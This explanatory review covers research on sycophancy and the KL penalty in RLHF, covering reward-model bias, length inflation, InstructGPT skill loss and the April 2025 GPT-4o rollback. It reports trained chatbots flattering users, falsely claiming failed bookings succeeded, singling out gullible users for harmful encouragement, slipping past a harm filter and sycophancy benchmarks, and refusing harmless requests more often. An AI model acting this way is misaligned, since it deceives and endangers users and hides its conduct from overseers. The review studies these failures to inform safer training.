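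A reward model may favour agreement strongly even when the gaps in its training data are small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still train a model to favour agreement in general. The model could then favour agreement with users who are wrong. They did not train reward models on these datasets, so finding out requires using reward models to score answers to false claims.

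### Scoring 128 answers to each prompt

Shapira and colleagues took their prompts from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built from existing question sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. For example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

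For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first and correct the user if necessary. They used two models to write the answers so that the result would not depend on a single model. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (three billion) and Beaver-7B (seven billion).

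The share of prompts that tilted towards agreement was similar for all three reward models, so larger models offered no obvious protection. It was also similar across question sets, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The other 60 to 70 per cent of prompts tilted towards correction, where the theory predicts that light training will reduce sycophancy. These reward models therefore favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others, whereas the preservation view requires them to ignore agreement.

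The share counts a tiny gap the same as a large one. With 64 answers on each side, the standard error of the gap is about 0.18 times the spread of scores within a group, so sampling noise alone could make many nearly neutral prompts appear to favour one side. Gaps of that size still matter. In the worked example, a margin of a tenth of the spread raised flattery from 10 to 15 per cent with 10 nats of KL. In one of the templates listed in the appendix, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is not a fault. If the headline figure included those prompts, they would inflate it.

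A larger concern is that both the agreeing and the correcting answers were written on instruction. The theorem requires the answers of each kind that the reference policy would give without such instructions, and instructed answers may differ in length or warmth as well as content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and used the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare persuasive sycophantic answers with two kinds of truthful answer. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that also explained the user's mistake, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The measured preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on the kind of correction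 used in the comparison. A reference policy that gives bare corrections would be easier to push towards agreement than one that also explains the mistake.

In the same study, crowdworkers who had not written the prompts and had no internet access chose between the sycophantic answers and the explained corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Having someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers, as Shapira and colleagues' conjecture suggests, is not enough to make ratings reliable when the raters can't check the facts.

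### Best-of-N as a test of optimisation pressure

Best-of-N applies pressure from a reward model without training anything. The sampler draws N answers from a fixed policy and returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the rate of agreement by exactly

N × Cov( A, U^(N−1) )

Here U is the share of the policy's own answers that score no higher than the given answer. When N is 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely as before, while a median answer almost disappears. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so the scale of the reward has no effect, and N plays the role that β plays in training. Best-of-N changes no weights, so drift through shared parameters cannot explain a rise in agreement under it.

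The researchers sorted prompts by the tilt they had measured and then ran best-of-N on LLaMA3-SFT-v2, a supervised fine-tuned model. As N increased, the share of selected answers that were sycophantic rose on prompts that tilted towards agreement and fell on the others. The researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and select the answers, so it was to be expected that the tilt would predict the selection to some extent. But they measured the tilt on answers written under instruction, and the selection was among answers that a different model wrote without those instructions. This weakens the objection about style, because a preference confined to the instructed answers would not have predicted the selection so well.

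Sycophancy can rise overall even when the reward favours agreement on only a minority of prompts. Suppose the base rate of agreement is 10 per cent on every prompt, and training shifts 35 per cent of prompts towards agreement and the other 65 per cent equally far towards correction, in log-odds. With a shift of 0.1, average agreement falls to 9.8 per cent. With a shift of 2, it rises to 16.7 per cent, because a rate of 10 per cent has much more room to rise than to fall. The shift is inversely proportional to β, so in this example sycophancy falls slightly under a strong penalty and clearly rises under a weak one. Base rates differ widely in practice. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave the same prompts to 14 released models, inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent.

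Sharma and colleagues had earlier obtained mixed results with the Claude 2 preference model. They used it to pick the best of N answers, with N up to 32, from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As N increased, two forms of sycophancy became less common: changing an answer to fit the user's suggestion and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Both results suggest that the preference model favoured accuracy on these prompts. But best-of-N produced even less sycophancy when they added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the preference model scored it.

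They also tested a strongly sycophantic starting policy by instructing the model to agree with misconceptions, then using the preference model to select the best of 4,096 answers. Selection made the answers more truthful on average, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75 per cent of the selected answers were still sycophantic. With an idealised scorer that always prefers the truth, the figure was about 25 per cent. The samples therefore often included truthful answers that the preference model scored below sycophantic ones.

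### From selection to training

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes about poems more often as reinforcement learning against the same preference model progressed, although best-of-N had reduced this behaviour. Feedback sycophancy, praising a text more when the user claims to like it, also rose. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it.

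The opposite results for the poems are hard to explain from the reward on those prompts alone. Training on other prompts may have taught the policy a general habit of going along with the user, which carried over to poetry through shared weights. But the two experiments also started from different policies. Best-of-N with 32 samples adds at most 2.5 nats of KL, and longer training might have reached rare, high-scoring answers that reversed the effect. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Sharma and colleagues leave the interaction between the preference model and the training algorithm to future work.

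Shapira and colleagues tested one trained policy, a checkpoint that other researchers had trained from LLaMA3-SFT-v2 using PPO. It was more sycophantic than LLaMA3-SFT-v2 on the full set of prompts. The checkpoint's name includes "segment-ppo", which suggests that it comes from *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025). The method in that paper scores segments of an answer separately and uses a single KL coefficient. If the checkpoint does come from that paper, sycophancy rose despite a global penalty. But its reward would then not be one of the three that Shapira and colleagues measured, so the comparison cannot show that the measured tilt caused the rise. A single pair of checkpoints also cannot show how much sycophancy a stronger penalty would have prevented.

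Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled training experiment with a language model as the judge. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under two rubrics, one that rewarded the value and one that rewarded its opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections, even of factual errors. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9 per cent of test prompts, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites and 37.9 per cent under a neutral judge. The difference between value and opposite was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. With 20 values chosen at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

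The average difference of 3 points is a shift of about 0.12 in log-odds, much smaller than the shift of 2 in the worked example. The difference grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, and it was still growing when training ended, so those runs may have stopped well short of the ideal policy. Changing the reward changed sycophancy in the expected direction, but the experiment compared rubrics and did not vary the strength of a KL penalty.

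Shapira and colleagues did not vary the KL coefficient in training either. Instead, they used the scores of the 128 answers to each prompt to calculate whether agreement would rise at KL coefficients from 1 down to 0.01. At 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's relative weight by about 22,000, so the calculation can depend on one or two of the 128 answers. It also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, so it doesn't measure how much sycophancy PPO or GRPO would produce at each coefficient.

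## Two early experiments that raised the KL coefficient

If a small KL coefficient lets an unwanted behaviour grow, the obvious remedy is a larger one. Two older papers tried this in training runs, though neither tracked sycophancy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (October 2023) tripled the coefficient to see whether answers would stop getting longer. OpenAI's researchers had already raised it a hundredfold in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (March 2022) to see whether their models would regain skills that had declined during training. The reward models in the 2023 experiment favoured long answers, whereas the 2022 reward did not score the declining skills.

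### Longer answers

Singhal and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains general questions with long answers that people compared. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes used as preferences. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was instructed to write both a better and a worse answer. The preferred answer was the longer one in only 56 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 60 per cent of Stack pairs and 63 per cent of RLCD pairs. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. A slight imbalance in preference data can therefore become a strong preference in the reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues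 could only suggest that this might happen with agreement.

With a KL coefficient of 0.04, PPO made answers longer in all three settings. To find out how much of the extra reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared average rewards before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for 2 per cent of the gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a higher KL coefficient, the WebGPT figure was 15 per cent, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

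In a further run, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to judge harmlessness, and it tended to give longer answers lower scores. PPO against that reward did not lengthen the answers. This suggests that PPO itself does not cause the growth in length, which earlier researchers had largely dismissed as an artefact of the algorithm.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

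reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, then compared the policies' answers with those from the supervised model. The length-only policies won 56, 59 and 64 per cent of these comparisons, while policies trained on the real reward models won 58, 58 and 63 per cent. The judges may favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave longer text than the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48 and 52 per cent of comparisons.

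The length-only runs give some of the best evidence for the penalty. A reward that counts tokens doesn't measure whether they make sense. When Singhal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the win rate fell from 64 to 51 per cent on RLCD and from 56 to 53 per cent on WebGPT, and hardly changed on Stack. They suggest that repetitive or broken text has a high KL divergence from the starting model, so the penalty steers the policy towards longer answers that are also more descriptive. This fits the preservation view, at least for general writing quality.

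### Tripling the coefficient

The researchers then went back to the learned reward models and raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. Larger values interfered with learning. Rewards in the table are comparable only within a column, since each setting has its own reward model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RL (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Length with coefficient 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
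| Length with coefficient 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Average reward before RL | −0.45 | 0.05 | 4.4 |
| Reward with coefficient 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 5.50 |
| Reward with coefficient 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.30 | 5.20 |
| Win rate of the 0.12 run against the 0.04 run | 45% | 45% | 43% |

On WebGPT the stronger penalty removed 85 per cent of the growth in length and 44 per cent of the gain in reward. On RLCD it removed none of the growth in length and 27 per cent of the gain in reward. On Stack it removed 13 per cent of the growth in length and 64 per cent of the gain in reward, but the true effect on length may have been larger, because the test cut answers off at 256 tokens and the original run was already at that limit. The simulated judges preferred the weaker penalty in all three settings.

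For an ideal policy with Gaussian scores and lengths, tripling β would cut both the growth in length and the gain in reward to a third. None of the three settings came close to this on both measures. The runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps, and PPO often ends well short of the ideal policy, so the exchange rate from the worked example is a poor guide to any single run. The direction of the drift was more predictable, since answers stayed longer than the supervised model's in every setting.

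Targeting length directly sometimes worked better than raising the KL coefficient. On RLCD, Singhal and colleagues left the coefficient at 0.04 and reduced the reward by one standard deviation for every 50 tokens of answer length. This run reached the same reward-model score as the run with the tripled coefficient, 5.20, with answers of 72 tokens instead of 97. On Stack, they retrained the reward model on data in which longer and shorter answers won equally often. Answers then averaged 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to the original run's answers 57 per cent of the time. Neither method was reliable. The length penalty stopped the policy from learning on the other two datasets, and the reward model trained on balanced WebGPT data was barely better than chance.

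Having some KL penalty matters more consistently than these results might suggest. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries averaged 51 tokens with a coefficient of 0.05 and 220 with no penalty. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58 per cent of the time. But the same coefficient did not keep length steady in dialogue, where one of their models went from 513 to 689 tokens.

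### Skills outside the reward

The OpenAI paper describes InstructGPT, a family of models trained from GPT-3 to follow customers' instructions. The reward model scored answers to prompts that customers had submitted, mostly requests for writing and brainstorming. OpenAI also tested the models on public benchmarks that played no part in the reward. SQuADv2 contains questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. DROP requires counting or arithmetic on facts in a passage. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a story.

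The table gives scores for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples. RL here means PPO with the default KL coefficient of 0.02.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | RL | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
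| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative) | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

F1 and BLEU measure how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer. The supervised column is only a rough guide to the reference policy, because RL started from a different supervised model, trained for two epochs instead of 16 and with some pretraining text mixed in.

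The researchers compared two ways to reverse the losses, both on their smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters. Its SQuADv2 score had fallen from GPT-3's 58.9 to 48.1, and its DROP score from 25.4 to 21.6. First they raised the KL coefficient in steps up to 2.0, with the original GPT-3 as the reference policy. Even at 2.0, the model did not fully recover on either benchmark, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply. The researchers report similar results when the reference was the policy from which RL started.

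The alternative was to keep training on pretraining text during RL. For every RL episode the researchers drew eight passages from GPT-3's pretraining data and added updates that made those passages more probable:

expected reward − β × KL(trained ‖ reference) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

With γ at 20 or more, the 1.3-billion-parameter model regained its losses on the two benchmarks. The researchers used 27.8 for models of all sizes. The paper plots the loss of reward but doesn't tabulate it, and describes it as minimal at a suitable γ and significant for the larger KL coefficients. Labellers' ratings barely depended on the exact γ. By contrast, when the researchers varied β while keeping the pretraining text, ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. The pretraining updates also doubled the training time.

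### Why the larger coefficient did not restore the skills

The reward probably did not simply overpower the penalty. If one answer scores a full point higher than another, an ideal policy with β at 2.0 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by only 1.6. Such a policy would behave almost like GPT-3 on customers' prompts. Supervised fine-tuning is not an obvious cause either, since in longer runs of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP began above GPT-3's and declined as RL went on.

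A better explanation is that the penalty was computed on customers' prompts, so it did not stop changes to shared weights from altering the model's behaviour on other kinds of text. Pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing than those prompts. The OpenAI researchers similarly concluded that the pretraining distribution is critical for keeping these capabilities.

The comparison also changed the direction of the KL. Lambert explains that maximising the probability of a fixed set of text amounts to minimising KL in the opposite direction, which penalises the loss of common behaviour more heavily. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the recovery came from the broader text and how much from the change of direction. A KL penalty computed on pretraining passages would have helped to separate the two effects.

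It is also unclear whether the models lost skill or changed style. On SQuADv2, DROP and translation, the 175-billion-parameter model had to write an answer, and its scores fell well below the supervised model's. On HellaSwag, RTE (logical inference) and SST (sentiment), the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed options, so style mattered less, and the scores rose slightly. If labellers preferred full sentences to the short phrases that SQuADv2 expects, the reward favoured part of the change. The six-billion-parameter model's results fit this explanation less well, since its RTE and SST scores fell along with the others. Style probably accounts for some of the decline, but the published scores do not show how much.

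### What the experiments imply for honesty and sycophancy

Sycophancy resembles response length wherever the reward model scores agreement higher. A larger KL coefficient should then reduce it, but should also limit the improvements that training is meant to produce. In the worked example, tripling β from 0.05 to 0.15 would cut flattery from 45 to 18 per cent, still well above the starting rate of 10. Length is probably a more dramatic case than flattery, though. A correlation of 0.72 means length could account for about half the variation in reward between answers to one prompt, whereas flattery in the worked example accounted for at most 2 per cent in the small-tilt approximation. Length is also easy to see in any sample of answers.

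The benchmark results are relevant to a different risk, that honesty declines on prompts unlike those in training. The OpenAI researchers noticed that their models sometimes accepted false premises, and suspected that few training prompts contained them. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest InstructGPT model gave several possible reasons. GPT-3 also accepted the premise, so the example is not evidence that RL caused the problem. But a larger β gives no direct protection on prompts like this one if training leaves them out.

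Pretraining text may be the wrong anchor for honesty. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common myths, and RL raised the largest model's score from 27 to 75 per cent. Adding pretraining text lowered it to 69 per cent. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the same addition cut the score from 52 to 29 per cent, close to the supervised model's 27 per cent. The updates that restored reading comprehension therefore seem to have restored some of the internet's misconceptions too. TruthfulQA scores are reported only for the finished models, not at each KL coefficient, and the benchmark does not test whether a model gives in to a user who is wrong.

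### Partial repeats since 2025

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment directly in 2025 or 2026, but several papers cover parts of them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that answers approached the maximum length under plain PPO and stayed shorter with a KL penalty, consistent with Shen and colleagues' results. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tried five coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.5, but only to choose the best one as a baseline for its own method.

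*Echo Chamber* (2025) comes closer to a sweep that tracks one behaviour. It used models with 150 million parameters whose pretraining data included mathematical solutions in several formats. PPO made the models converge on one format, code in the style of a dataset called TinyGSM, unless the KL coefficient was high. A coefficient of 0.001 gave much the same result as no KL penalty.

A tuning note in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) also supports a stronger penalty. The paper reports keeping the KL of its PPO models below 6 because refusals of harmless requests rose steeply above that. Limiting overall drift seems to have held back this specific unwanted behaviour, although the note gives no refusal rates and does not establish whether the reward favoured refusal.

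Length bias has persisted. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward to account for length kept them at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues had earlier changed the reward model instead, giving it one output that tracks length and another trained to ignore it. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), this brought the second output's correlation with length close to zero and largely preserved its accuracy. The same paper reports that the best KL coefficient depends strongly on how reliable the feedback is, so a value that works with one group of raters may fail with another.

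Recent work on lost skills has also moved away from the coefficient. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) restricts the direction of each weight update, using the model's loss on reference data as a stand-in for its general abilities. Lambert lists InstructGPT's pretraining updates among techniques that developers add to stabilise one system and usually drop in the next. He also describes TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. Its developers found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set the coefficient to zero.

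## Training on user feedback when two per cent of users reward harm

In the experiments with a larger KL coefficient, answers got longer and reading comprehension got worse across much of a model's output. A behaviour can also change for only a few users, which barely changes the average KL over all prompts. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one run, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users and give them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

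### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter Meta model that had already gone through safety training, and put it in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence and wants approval | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
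| Booking-assistance | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political-questions | A user with strong views asks a loaded question | To agree, even with extreme views |

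In each round of training, the model held thousands of new conversations, and a second language model that knew what the user wanted rated the replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations became thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down examples. The model trained on these examples for one pass, and the updated model started the next round.

Almost none of Llama's replies were problematic at the start, apart from some in action-advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy-talk transcript, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asks for approval to sell medicine from work, and the trained model calls the plan clever and explains how to avoid being noticed. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful. So did models in preliminary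 runs with a simpler method that only imitates the best conversations, though more slowly and less reliably.

### Picking out the two per cent

In those runs every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which seems unrealistic for people seeking therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users are those whose approval a chatbot can win by harmful means. For example, they wanted it to endorse their overspending, while the other users wanted it to tell them to stop. Before replying, the model also saw notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

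When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model treated them almost as harmfully as when they made up a much larger share. It did not need the word "gullible" to identify them. In a run with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster. When the opening notes and messages were identical, so that only users' later replies could reveal their type, the model behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent with the others.

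The reward strongly favoured harmful validation for a few users and opposed it for the rest, so this was not a case of indifference or slight preference. If the two per cent of users who are gameable rate validation five points above honest advice, and everyone else rates it five points below, the average margin is 4.8 points in favour of honesty. A developer who checked only that average would expect training to make the model more honest. But the ideal policy adjusts its answers to each prompt, and for gameable users validation still scores five points higher.

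In a blog post with the same title, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A model can talk about Paris even if less than 5 per cent of its training text is about the city. In a round of 4,000 conversations, 2 per cent is still 80. Gameable users may also supply more than 2 per cent of the training examples, because only conversations with extreme ratings go into training.

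### How the training stayed near a reference

Williams and colleagues used Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a method that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed for single ratings instead of comparisons between two answers. It does not subtract a KL penalty from a reward. Each thumbs-up answer has a value, which training tries to raise:

value = σ( β × (r − z) )

Here r is the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, and z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two policies. The function σ rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 1. For a thumbs-down answer, r and z are swapped. A larger β makes the value level off sooner, so the policy has less to gain from moving further from the reference.

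Most of the runs used a β of 0.1. At that value, when an answer has become 100 times as probable and z is still zero, its gradient keeps 95 per cent of its original strength. At a β of 0.5, it would keep 33 per cent. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.1 as a default, but larger values, up to 0.5, when the reference model is already well trained. Their best value for Llama-3 8B Instruct itself was 0.25, though on different data. By that standard, Williams and colleagues anchored the model rather loosely.

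The term z is meant to discourage the model from making some kind of answer more probable everywhere, because z then rises along with r and the value stays flat. But KTO estimates a single z for each small batch, by pairing each prompt with the answer to a different prompt. A habit that appears only with 2 per cent of users would hardly raise z, so the term would do little against targeted harm.

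The penalty's effect also depends on whether the reference stays the original model or becomes the latest model at the start of each round, and the paper's pseudocode doesn't specify which. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time at first, and each round multiplies the odds by 2.7. After ten rounds the rate is 99.5 per cent. The KL divergence from the original model is then about 4.6 nats on those prompts, while the divergence from the previous round's model never exceeds 0.13 nats and adds up to only 0.5 over the ten rounds. A penalty whose reference moves every round can therefore allow a large change in small steps, even if it would resist the same change made all at once.

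Williams and colleagues do not report KL divergence for their trained models or compare different values of β, so their study does not directly test a KL penalty. Their results show that training with a weak KL penalty can produce narrowly targeted harm, but not how much of that harm a stronger penalty would have prevented.

### What dilution weakens

Raising the rate of a harmful answer from 1 per cent to 100 per cent requires a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, on the affected prompts. If those prompts are 2 per cent of the data, the average over all prompts, which an ordinary global KL penalty is applied to, rises by 0.09 nats.

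With a fixed β, averaging shrinks the extra reward and the penalty equally, so dilution does not make the change more worthwhile. At β = 0.05, the penalty for switching completely to the harmful answer is 0.23 on each affected prompt, and the switch is worthwhile only if the answer earns more than about that much extra reward. At a margin of 0.23, the ideal policy would give the harmful answer about half the time, and at 0.05 less than 3 per cent of the time. The fixed penalty therefore protects a small group of users as well as a large one, but it does not protect either group against a large margin like that of the gameable users.

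Dilution does weaken a limit on average KL. A rise of 0.09 nats takes up 1.5 per cent of a 6-nat limit, so the limit would not stop the change even if training used the rest for something useful.

This makes average KL an even weaker alarm. Suppose training has also added 10 nats of KL on every prompt to improve a score unrelated to harm, as in the worked example of the flattering answer. The log ratios of individual answers then have a standard deviation of 4.5 nats. An estimate of the KL from 1,000 answers has a standard error of 0.14 nats, larger than the rise of 0.09. Looking for individual answers with unusually high log ratios would not help much, since about 15 per cent of ordinary answers are at least 4.6 nats above the average.

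Grouping the answers to gameable users would help reveal a rise of 4.6 nats, because twenty such answers have a standard error of about 1 nat. But the developer would first have to know which users are gameable, and could then read the twenty answers instead.

### Safety data and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the model from becoming harmful by adding safety data to every round of training. They used preference comparisons from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, with the preferred answers as thumbs-up examples and the rejected ones as thumbs-down examples. Even when this data made up 75 per cent of the training examples, it reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. OpenAI's researchers had more success when they mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training, but their reward was not known to favour losing the skills they wanted to restore. In Williams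 and colleagues' experiment, the reward still strongly favoured harmful behaviour towards gameable users, and the model learned little from general safety data about how to treat them.

Filtering worked better in some settings and had side effects in others. GPT-4o-mini removed the conversations it judged harmful. In booking-assistance, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of them, which the filter tended to miss. In therapy-talk, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model produced more and more of them until the filter was rejecting nearly every conversation. Rejected conversations neither rewarded nor penalised the model. It seems to have learned from the milder conversations that more indulgent replies score higher, then become more indulgent than any example it had trained on. A behaviour can therefore grow without being directly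 rewarded, although a KL penalty on those prompts would still have resisted the change.

Standard tests detected little of the harm. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model completes sentences with abusive text. Scores rose a little for models trained on therapy-talk and political-questions when every user was gameable, but matched the original model's scores when only 2 per cent were. Training on action-advice lowered measured sycophancy even as harmful advice increased. Adding safety data to therapy-talk lowered measured sycophancy a good deal but left the harm largely in place, so a developer who relied on the tests might have thought the problem was solved.

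The test prompts lack the notes that mark a user as gullible, so the model can't react to them. A reader of the blog post suggested adding the notes to the tests. One of the researchers replied that this would probably reveal much more sycophancy, but had not yet tried it.

### Simulated users and later evidence

The simulations make the harm easier to learn than it would be in practice. The rating model's instructions state what gameable users want, and those users say so fairly plainly in their messages. The booking tool always fails. In action-advice, users who go ahead with the harmful action always enjoy it, which the researchers call unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does, and a small minority of users like these is enough to show that it can.

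Some human data suggest that such a minority exists, though probably a less extreme one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for agreeable answers in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. Among Chatbot Arena voters, the gap in favour of agreeable answers grew from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, but among HH-RLHF crowdworkers it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9, so the effect of high stakes depends on who gives the ratings. The same study shows that models adapt to notes about a user without further training. Placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

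*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up, did use an explicit KL penalty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comfort simulated users, using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and each user's final mood as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these approval-seekers from 0 to 50 per cent, then tested the models on 1,000 posts in which Reddit users ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. Other Reddit users had blamed half of the posters.

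When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the model targeted approval-seekers, much as in the earlier study. When they made up 24.6 per cent of users, it cleared at least 96 per cent of them, whether or not they were at fault. It cleared other at-fault posters less often than the untrained model did. When the conversations left out what users wanted, the model became more lenient with everyone. For each 10-point increase in the share of approval-seekers, the proportion of at-fault posters it cleared rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. The rise was nearly the same for posters who asked to be told if they were wrong.

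If that trend holds at small shares, a 2 per cent share of hidden approval-seekers would add less than one percentage point, although the smallest nonzero share tested was 12 per cent. Reward margins can explain why it matters whether the policy can tell users apart. If it can't, it responds to the average margin across all users, which a small minority barely changes, but if it can, it responds to each group's full margin, however small the group.

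Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward that seemed to ignore agreement. It used a language model's overall rating of the conversation instead of the user's mood, and the rating instructions did not mention agreement. When the share of approval-seekers rose from zero to 50 per cent, endorsement of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty still rose by 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The rating model could read the users' pleased replies, which probably passed on their preference.

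The runs without approval-seekers are good evidence for the preservation view. The Qwen models from these runs cleared 34 to 36 per cent of at-fault posters, compared with 34 per cent for the untrained model, and the rate moved by no more than 3 points at any distance from the starting model. For a Llama model trained without approval-seekers, however, the rate rose by 6 points on posts that asked for honesty. Since every run used the same KL coefficient, the stability may be due more to the absence of a reward for approval than to the penalty. Comparing the runs gives stronger evidence against using KL as an alarm. Among models at the same KL from the starting point, those trained with more approval-seekers endorsed at-fault posters more often, so the models that had become too lenient could not be identified from the KL figure alone.

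## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Part of the training reward had come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small chatbots had already learned to please simulated raters, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI published two explanations of what went wrong, and neither mentions a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used one or whether one failed. OpenAI did say that it thought another reward had kept sycophancy down until then.

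### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller explanation. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that the model was sycophantic in ways the company had not intended. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

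The earlier version had the same fault to a lesser degree. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the restored model, a March release known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. The company didn't go back further than GG because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

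### A weaker counterweight
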